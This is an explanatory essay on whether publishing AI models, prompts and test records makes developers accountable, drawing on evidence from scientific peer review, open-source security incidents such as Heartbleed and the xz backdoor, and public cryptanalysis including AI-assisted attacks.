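# Open evaluation of AI models and prompts by public peer review

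## What open evaluation is and how it is meant to make developers accountable

In open evaluation, a developer publishes an AI model, its instructions or the records of its tests, and anyone competent can examine them and publish what they find. The idea comes from scientific peer review and from open-source software, where strangers have long checked one another's work. Its supporters hope to learn more about what AI systems do. They also make the stronger claim that a developer whose work strangers can check will have to answer for its faults.

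A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, extends a given text one word or piece of a word at a time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which store nearly everything the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts: the architecture (the layout of the computation), the parameters (including the weights), and the code that runs the model.

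Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download to run the model. Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to a hosted, or closed, model, so outsiders can only send in text and get answers back. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, were closed and the next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

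Chatbot users rarely interact with the model alone. The developer's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. This prompt might set the tone, rule out certain topics or explain how to use a search tool. The same weights can give quite different answers with a different prompt or filter. A system's configuration is the full combination of its weights, prompts, tools, filters, settings, software and hardware.

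A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred mathematics problems with a point for each right answer. Developers use benchmarks to compare models. The scores are misleading if the questions or answers were in the training data, a problem known as contamination.

### What a developer can publish

Access to a model's weights gives a reviewer the most freedom. With enough hardware, she can run her own copy of the model as often as she likes, and nobody can change it without her knowing. She can also study its internal workings or retrain it slightly to see whether its safeguards still work. She cannot determine from the weights what the developer trained the model on.

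A reviewer who has the training data can search it for private information, illegal images, copyrighted text or benchmark questions. With the training code, another team can in principle check the developer's account of its method by repeating it. Few outside reviewers have the money to do so. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in all, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Reusing the code and prompts behind a benchmark score costs much less.

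A reviewer needs no special hardware to read a published system prompt, such as those xAI began releasing for its Grok chatbot in 2025, and may spot the line behind some odd behaviour. A behaviour specification, in which a developer sets out how its model should act, gives reviewers a standard to judge the model against. Without one, the developer can answer almost any complaint by saying that it intended the behaviour. Test transcripts, the full record of what testers typed and what came back, let readers mark the answers again and catch mistakes in the original marking, but they don't show tests that the developer ran and left out.

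People disagree about how much of this a release must include to count as "open". *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes openness, meaning permissive licences, from completeness, meaning the availability of everything that went into making the model. Most releases it describes include only the architecture and the final weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the software used to prepare the data and train the system, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the developer can legally share.

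DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, is a borderline case. Anyone can download its weights, so a reviewer can establish how it behaves and publish the evidence, which is open evaluation by any reasonable standard. But according to Wan and colleagues' scoring, DeepSeek disclosed only the size of the training data, not its languages or subject matter, and outsiders can neither access the data nor rebuild it from the details given. Anyone can rerun a benchmark and perhaps get the same result, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check the data to see whether that result reflects ability or memorised answers. Most open-weight models are in this position. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the data information required by the open-source definition. A public consortium in Switzerland has gone further, releasing a national model with its weights,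 data and training code.

### Neighbouring practices

In journal peer review, an editor picks a few experts to read a paper, usually in confidence, and then decides whether to publish it. Open evaluation has no editor and no final decision. The product being evaluated may already have millions of users, and the evaluation can continue for as long as people are interested.

A contracted audit differs from open evaluation in that the developer chooses the examiner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluation by the developer itself (first-party), by contractors (second-party) and by people with no commercial tie to it (third-party). It describes third parties as more numerous, more varied in background and more independent. Contractors can see things that a developer would never publish, especially in embedded assessments,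 where outsiders get access much like an employee's. Governments are now pushing for contracted audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, is done by staff, contractors and strangers. It counts as open evaluation when the red team works on published material and publishes the results. A public leaderboard ranks models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Others can check the ranking only if the organisers publish the questions and answers as well as the scores, which brings the exercise close to open evaluation.

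Outsiders can test a hosted model through the provider's service, but on the provider's terms. Bommasani and colleagues note that those terms often forbid safety research, under threat of a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such research.

### What accountability requires

Accountability here means that a developer must answer for faults and can face consequences for them. This definition follows the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal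 as bad publicity. They don't have to follow every time, but the possibility of them distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

Publication alone does not meet this definition. Bovens argues that freedom of information may give a forum what it needs to scrutinise a government, but does not guarantee that any forum will do so. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view of AI, calling transparency a foundation for accountability that often needs separate verification on top. *LAAF* (2026) adapts Bovens's scheme to applications built on language models. It has five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats accountability as absent if any is missing.

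Open evaluation fits this scheme awkwardly. "Anyone competent" is not really a forum, because volunteer reviewers cannot oblige a company to reply, let alone fine it. They are probably more like the ombudsmen and audit offices that Bovens discusses, many of which can expose mismanagement and suggest remedies but must leave enforcement to a parliament. On that reading, reviewers supply evidence, and customers, the press, regulators or courts have to apply the pressure. Whether they do depends more on law and markets than on how much a developer has published.

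### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument that publication makes developers accountable runs as follows.

1. What the developer publishes is what it has in use.
2. Competent people look at it.
3. They find the faults that matter.
4. Others can confirm a finding.
5. A confirmed finding leads to correction or penalty.

In an invented example, a company called Tarn runs a chatbot that advises tenants, and publishes its weights and system prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to favour settling with the landlord. As a side effect, many answers leave out the deadline after which a tenant can no longer sue. A housing lawyer notices the instruction, asks the model 200 questions, finds the deadline missing from 60 answers and publishes the transcripts. A university group repeats the test and finds it missing from 57. A newspaper reports the findings, and Tarn deletes the instruction.

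Tarn could truthfully say that it had opened its system to public review even if the review failed in one of several ways. Tarn might have rewritten the live prompt in the spring without updating the published one, in which case the lawyer's finding is about a chatbot that nobody uses, and any faults in the real one stay hidden. The files might be accurate, but downloaded only by programmers who want to build their own products. Lawyers might look, but report a rude tone and some outdated addresses and fail to notice the missing deadline. The university group, running the model with different settings, might find the deadline missing from 9 answers out of 200, and Tarn might dismiss the first result as a fluke. Or everyone might agree about the fault and Tarn might do nothing, because its customers are landlords' associations and no regulator covers chatbots.

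All five premises have to hold for the same fault. If each held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). At 90 per cent each, the figure would be about 59 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the premises are probably not independent, since reviewers who see their reports ignored will presumably stop looking for faults.

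*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper on outside scrutiny of advanced language models, lists six requirements for such scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Publishing a model provides access and helps with independence, because reviewers don't need anyone's permission. But it doesn't pay reviewers for their time or make anyone responsible for directing effort towards the gravest risks.

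Two points support the argument. Bommasani and colleagues prefer public disclosure to private reporting in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and no one could have known in advance which of them would. Bovens observes that accountability also works by anticipation. A developer that expects scrutiny may fix a fault before anyone finds it, though that expectation probably depends on earlier cases in which someone examined a system and the developer faced consequences.

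### How much developers disclose

The most systematic count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on.) In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

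The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Much of that fall may come from changes to the indicators, of which 55 were new and only nine carried over unchanged. Fewer companies also cooperated. Of the 23 that the team approached, 7 wrote their own reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before, and reports the team compiled itself scored about half as high. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, OpenAI stopped naming the firm that supplied its computing power, and Mistral, which had released the weights of its earlier flagship model, kept those of its new one private.

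For open evaluation the individual items matter more than the average. Wan and colleagues report these counts:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Weights | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability tests | 2 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
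| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning tests of its safeguards | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies publish their results but mostly withhold what an outsider would need to check them. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores sell products, while findings about risk could invite lawsuits, and that pending copyright cases discourage openness about data. Six of the thirteen also had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for outsiders to know which model they are testing.

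Whether a company releases its model weights is a poor guide to how transparent it is about other things. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies that released weights averaged 50 points and the other eight about 35, but most of that gap comes from IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the open-weight group averages 39. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both in that group, scored 32 and 26, while Writer, which kept its weights private, scored 72.

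That edition covered the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, which they have since replaced. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise later scores. Reviewers would learn more from a summary than from what most companies disclosed in 2025, but they could not use it to search the data for benchmark questions.

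## Evidence from the sciences on open peer review and shared data

Scientific journals provide a way to test two of the five premises, that competent people look and that they find the faults that matter. Medical editors have run experiments on their own reviewers since the 1990s, and AI conferences later began doing the same.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In 1998, Godlee and colleagues tested how well reviewers for a general medical journal could find faults in a paper. They took a paper the journal had accepted, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reviewers who returned a report mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and many mentioned none.

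In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe a larger test at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly, and Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion about training from ten studies. Reviewers caught biased randomisation most often. This flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments can invalidate the whole result, yet fewer than 40 per cent of the reviewers who did not reject the paper reported it.

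By these counts, a single expert catches about three major errors in ten. The true figure may be a little higher, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not bother to list the rest. Adding reviewers helps less with some errors than with others, because some are much harder to see. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially prone to miss errors concerning the context of a study. If each reviewer had a 29 per cent chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, three would catch about 64 per cent of errors and ten about 97 per cent. But if 19 reviewers in 20 overlook an error, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten would miss it (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). More reviewers of the same kind will mostly find the same faults again, so open evaluation has more to gain from drawing in different kinds of people.

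### What changed when reviewers signed

Open peer review can mean naming the reviewers, publishing their reports, or both. To test the effect of naming, Godlee and colleagues asked randomly chosen reviewers in their planted-error experiment to sign their reports. The two groups that signed found an average of 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses, while the two unsigned groups found 2.1 and 1.9. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

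In three later trials, editors instead scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven items, such as whether it dealt with the study's method and backed up its comments. The BMJ's researchers regarded a difference of 0.4 points as the smallest that mattered. They also acknowledged that the scale does not measure whether a review is accurate, so a reviewer could score well while making mistaken criticisms.

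In the first of these trials, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) invited two reviewers for each of 125 manuscripts, one to be named to the authors and one to stay anonymous. The British Journal of Psychiatry ran a similar trial, published in 2000, and got 358 reviews from people who had agreed in advance to be named if randomly assigned to that group. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...*, by van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), all the reviewers signed the reviews that went to the authors, but half also learned, after agreeing to review, that the BMJ might post the signed report online.

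| | BMJ, 1999: named to authors | British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000: named to authors | BMJ, 2010: signed report may go online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score, open v. control | 3.09 v. 3.06 | 3.35 v. 3.14 | 0.04 apart |
| Time spent, open v. control | Similar | 2.05 v. 1.65 hours | 182 v. 157 minutes |
| Recommendation, open v. control | 56% v. 47% favourable (could be chance) | 18% v. 33% for rejection | 62% v. 57% for acceptance (could be chance) |
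| Unwilling to take part | 35% if named, 23% if anonymous | 24% refused or did not reply | 55%, before learning their group |

Only the psychiatric trial found a statistically significant gain in review quality, and the gain of 0.21 points was about half what the BMJ considered worthwhile. Signed reviews in that trial were also slightly more courteous (4.51 versus 4.27 out of 5), though few reviewers in either group were rude. A few years later, in an argument for open review, Godlee counted five trials, four of which found no difference in quality.

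Signing had drawbacks. In two of the three trials, reviewers in the open group took longer, and in the psychiatric trial they were much less inclined to recommend rejection. Some people refused to take part. Only the 1999 trial offers a fair comparison of willingness, because the researchers assigned people to a group before inviting them. The 55 per cent in the 2010 trial is hard to interpret, since all the invited reviewers heard about the study before they knew which group they would be in. Those who took part had therefore already accepted that their reports might go online, and van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that such people may have been careful reviewers to begin with. At the psychiatric journal, reviewers who refused to be named wrote worse reports than those who agreed, so losing them may not matter much.

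The BMJ's editors favoured signed reviews anyway, because they thought it unjust for anonymous reviewers to judge authors whose names they knew. The trials reassured them that ending reviewers' anonymity would do little harm. Fairness is a respectable reason for openness, but it is a different reason from catching more errors.

### Publishing the reports

Journals have found it easier to publish reviews than to name the reviewers. In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) studied five Elsevier journals that began posting the reports on accepted papers, using records of 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017 and a set of similar journals for comparison. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6 to 30.9 per cent, but it was already falling and also fell at the comparison journals. After allowing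 for the trend, Bravo and colleagues found that publication had no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or time taken. Reviewers could choose whether to sign the published reports, and 8.1 per cent did. The study did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors.

In 2020, Nature began letting authors choose whether to publish the peer review reports on their papers. It now publishes the reports on every accepted research paper submitted on or after 16 June 2025, according to its publisher's announcement, *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard* (2025). Reviewers stay anonymous unless they decide otherwise. Readers can also see the reports on Nature's paper about DeepSeek-R1. The reports on rejected papers remain private, so outsiders can't see which faults led to rejection.

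It is unclear who reads these files. In *Transparent Peer Review*, Bradford quotes a physician, Christian Gaebler, who welcomed the change but expected to look at few of the reports himself and wondered who would. Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, mentioned young researchers learning how to review, and said a report could serve as a record if someone later challenged the paper. Timothy Behrens, who edits the biology journal eLife, made a stronger case for public criticism. Authors can send a rejected paper unrevised to one journal after another until a set of reviewers misses the flaw, and making the first criticism public prevents this. A company could presumably try one auditor after another in the same way until it got a favourable result, and making the first finding public would prevent that too.

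### When two committees review the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that in 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. When Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

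Cortes and Lawrence traced much of this to taste. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

score<sub>ij</sub> = f<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here f is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, b is how generous the reviewer generally is, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55) was personal opinion. They also warn against treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, because two committees that picked papers by counting the references would agree perfectly.

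Reviewers might agree more often about AI models than about papers, because whether a chatbot omits a legal deadline is a more factual question than whether a paper is novel enough. The 2021 results give mixed support for this. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers responsible for the disputed papers, and 48 per cent of the answers described a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it judged to be a fatal flaw.

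Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. Many complaints about AI systems are also ethical, and two competent reviewers may well disagree about whether a given behaviour is a fault at all.

ICLR, a conference comparable to NeurIPS, posts its reviews and scores publicly. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from nine years of these scores that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, a rate similar to that at NeurIPS. Its method somewhat understated disagreement when tested against the 2021 experiment. Any improvement in reviewers' consistency from making reviews public is too small to see in these estimates.

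Huang found no clear trend over time, but Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found one in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. In their simulations, rerunning the conference with new reviewers would again accept 56 per cent of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2027. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Huang used final scores, which reviewers settle after reading one another's comments, while Arbuzov and colleagues used first scores and also saw no trend in the final ones.

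How scores change during discussion matters for any public review. In 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers, and agreement rose while the selection got slightly worse. Real discussion can bring new information, but at NeurIPS in 2021 it only raised the correlation between two committees' average scores from 0.575 to 0.586. People who test a chatbot after reading someone else's complaint may likewise confirm the complaint too readily. Ten such reports are probably worth less than three from people who had not seen each other's work.

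Reviewing on this scale also takes a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate the first round for ICLR 2027 at 188 working years, assuming three hours for each of 125,048 reviews.

### Repeating the work, and getting the data to do it

For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 peer-reviewed studies from three psychology journals. They used new participants and, where they could get them, the original materials. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant result. Only 36 per cent of the repeats did, and the average effect was about half as large.

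The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that some of the repeats differed from the originals in ways that could explain the failures, and that some would fail by chance even if every original finding were true. Both points are fair, and a single failed repeat does not show that the first result was wrong. Still, the project exposed a weakness across the field that the journals' reviewers had not prevented and could hardly have seen by reading one paper at a time. Shared materials helped, but finding the weakness took people willing to spend months repeating someone else's experiment.

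Checking the calculations in a paper takes less work than repeating the experiment, but it requires the data, and authors who promise to share their data often don't. In 2006, Wicherts and colleagues reported that they had requested the data behind 141 articles in American Psychological Association journals. The authors had agreed to share their data, but 73 per cent did not. In 2022, Gabelica and colleagues reported that they had requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had stated that they would share it, and received it from 122 (6.8 per cent).

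Requiring authors to deposit their data works much better. After the journal Cognition introduced such a rule, Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) found that the share of articles saying their data were available rose from 25 to 78 per cent. They then tried to recompute the main results of 35 articles whose data were usable. They reproduced the results of 11 articles unaided and another 11 with the authors' help, but could not reproduce at least one number in each of the other 13. None of the discrepancies clearly overturned a paper's conclusions. The deposited data made it possible to find these errors, but a team still had to repeat the analyses to find them.

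### What carries over to AI

The lesson about promises to share data applies most directly to AI evaluation. A developer that offers its test records "on request" gives outsiders much less than one that posts them, even if the offer is sincere.

The figure of three errors in ten applies less well here, because it describes people who only read. A reviewer of a published system prompt is in roughly the same position and will probably miss a lot. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can test it thousands of times in the hours a journal reviewer spends on one report, so their work is more like the psychologists' replications, at a small fraction of the price. They still may not get the developer's results, since a model's outputs vary between runs and other teams have failed to reproduce some published language-model studies.

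While the five Elsevier journals were publishing review reports, fewer than one in three reviewers accepted an editor's personal invitation. Nobody invites the reviewers of a published model, and the journal trials offer no evidence about how many people would review without an invitation. A famous chatbot will attract testers anyway, but a benefits office's chatbot may attract none. Reviewers' reluctance to sign their reports is also relevant to AI, because researchers may hope to work for the companies they criticise or depend on them for access. A scheme that requires names could therefore lose some of its best-informed critics.

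Another difference is that a published paper does not change, so two reviewers who disagree about it can be sure they read the same text, and a third can settle the matter years later. The provider of a hosted model may change it between tests, and reviewers may then disagree because they tested different versions, without either having made an error.

*Position* (2026) proposes that AI conferences require authors to submit their logs, results and evaluation code, and that reviewers formally rate whether these are consistent with the paper. This is a compromise between only reading a paper and repeating its experiments. Reviewers could catch a miscalculated score without paying to run the model again, but they would still have to trust the authors that the logs came from the model named in the paper.

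## Evidence from open-source software and public cryptography

Open-source software, like a published AI model, has no editor to invite reviewers. Anyone may read the code while it is public, but reviewing it is voluntary. Several decades of open-source development show how often strangers review such code and what they find.

### Linus's law

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, first presented in 1997, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who built the Linux operating system by releasing rough versions early and letting users send back corrections. Raymond's fuller wording is a little more cautious. It says that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon identify almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

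Linus's law claims that people will look at public code and that looking is enough to find the bugs. These claims match the second and third premises of the argument for open evaluation, and either can be false even if the other is true. Raymond was also thinking mostly of ordinary bugs, such as crashes, which many users encounter without searching. A security flaw usually does nothing until an attacker sends the right input, so someone has to look for it.

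### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. At the end of 2011, its developers added a feature called the heartbeat. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection is alive. The new code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

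A core OpenSSL developer reviewed the change that introduced the Heartbleed bug before accepting it. The code shipped in March 2012, and the flaw remained in the public code until April 2014, when Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, reported it independently. By then it affected about half a million secure web servers, according to the monitoring firm Netcraft.

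After Heartbleed, Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full-time. A huge number of companies relied on the code, and each could assume that somebody else was reading it. The bug was a missing check that is easy to understand once someone points it out, so Heartbleed is mainly evidence against the claim that people read open-source code. The people who found it were professionals paid to look for flaws.

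### How long flaws survive

Heartbleed was not unusually old. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that security flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average before someone fixes them. The average ranged from about two years for the Chromium browser to about seven for OpenSSL. The estimate leaves out flaws nobody has found yet, so the true average is probably longer.

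The flaws' lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which a flaw's chance of being found in the coming year is the same however long it has survived. With an average lifetime of four years, half of all flaws would last more than 2.8 years and about 8 per cent more than ten (e<sup>−10/4</sup> ≈ 0.08). Old public code therefore has fewer of its original flaws left, but the remaining ones are no more likely to be found soon than when they were new.

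Meneely and Williams tested Linus's law more directly in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). In one version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files changed by fewer. This suggests that having many contributors is weak evidence that anyone has checked the code for security. It doesn't show that extra developers make code less secure, because heavily edited files are probably also the most complicated, and editing a file is different from reviewing it.

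Closed code has no better record. In 2020, the security firm Check Point found a critical 17-year-old flaw in Microsoft's Windows server software.

### The xz Utils backdoor

Whoever attacked xz Utils took advantage of the shortage of maintainers. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained this compression tool, which comes with most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin, who had mentioned mental health problems, to hand over some control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

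Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as test files in the project's public repository. The script that activated it was only in the packages that Linux distributors download to build the software. A programmer who read the repository carefully would have been reading something slightly different from what went onto people's machines, so the attack also defeated the premise that what the developer publishes is what it has in use. (Programmers have partial remedies, such as reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a program came from the published source.)

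Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, noticed in March 2024 that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He was measuring performance at the time and did not suspect an attack. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils and published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions.

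Because the code was open, Freund could trace the cause without anyone's permission, and others could confirm it within hours. But reviewers had already missed the backdoor, and Freund might never have investigated if it had run a little faster.

### AI models as reviewers

In October 2026, the PHP project issued emergency fixes for two flaws in its programming language, which an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Both flaws could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in one of them, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP would later treat as valid. Security researchers had long known about this weak spot. *php2shell*, a write-up by Calif, one of the firms that found the flaws, starts from a similar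 memory-limit flaw that Stefan Esser reported in 2004.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security team Wiz independently found both flaws some weeks later, using models from OpenAI and Google. Two teams found the same flaws within weeks of each other in code that has been public for decades, so the models have probably made such flaws much easier to find. Calif stressed that its staff's knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. It also said it used only generally available models and no special tools, so an attacker with similar expertise could have done the same.

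Attackers first tried to use the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Daubois (2026), a member of the PHP security team, recounts in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong* that news of the flaws leaked on 20 October and that the PHP team released the fixes a day early. European and British cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline while they waited for the fixes.

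The damage seems to have been limited. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the situation in late October. On 28 October, however, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

The PHP Foundation had known about one of the flaws since 2024. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Foundation's statement that work on a fix had stalled for months. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project had one full-time staff member, the same number OpenSSL had when Heartbleed came to light. AI models have increased the number of reviewers but not the number of people who fix the flaws reviewers find.

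### Why cryptographers publish their designs

Cryptography offers the strongest precedent for open evaluation, because cryptographers trust a design only after it has withstood public attack. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. This rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is practical because a key is short and its owner can replace it in minutes, while a design that thousands of people use will eventually leak and takes years to replace. If the design does not need to be secret, its designers lose little by publishing it, and critics can help them find its flaws.

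AI models have no such division between a public design and a short secret. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a developer that relies on those safeguards loses some protection by publishing the weights.

In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a new encryption standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard or AES. Fifteen designs qualified, and the competing teams tried to break one another's. Rivals found a serious weakness in one candidate, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and after a quarter of a century, the best attacks of this kind still work only against weakened versions. For example, an attack on seven rounds needs 2<sup>105</sup> messages encrypted under the victim's key,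 more than anyone could ever collect.

### SIKE and HAWK

NIST started a similar competition in 2016 for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that should withstand attacks by a future quantum computer. One candidate, SIKE, built on an idea that David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that recovered SIKE's secret key in about an hour on a single processor core.

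Their attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Jao said afterwards that the mathematical literature contains a lot of deep work that cryptographers, himself included, do not know well. In eleven years of public study, specialists had therefore missed a weakness that people with a different background could see, much as reviewers of medical papers tend to overlook the same errors. The competition still worked, because the attack broke SIKE before it became a standard.

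Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was then unreleased, found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had passed two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Agents running the model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Their operator was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

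In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observes that the attack combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He argues that too few people have ever studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. On this view, even cryptography, the field with the best review, has had too few reviewers.

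### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. The statement says the weaknesses have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

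They also did not say which methods are affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the flaws merely weaken a method's assumptions or break it completely, and that alarming rumours spread in the absence of this information. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies had told officials they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Outsiders cannot tell how much that would be. According to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, US authorities judged that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to the methods in question. That judgement is somewhat reassuring, but the public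 has to trust it without seeing the work behind it.

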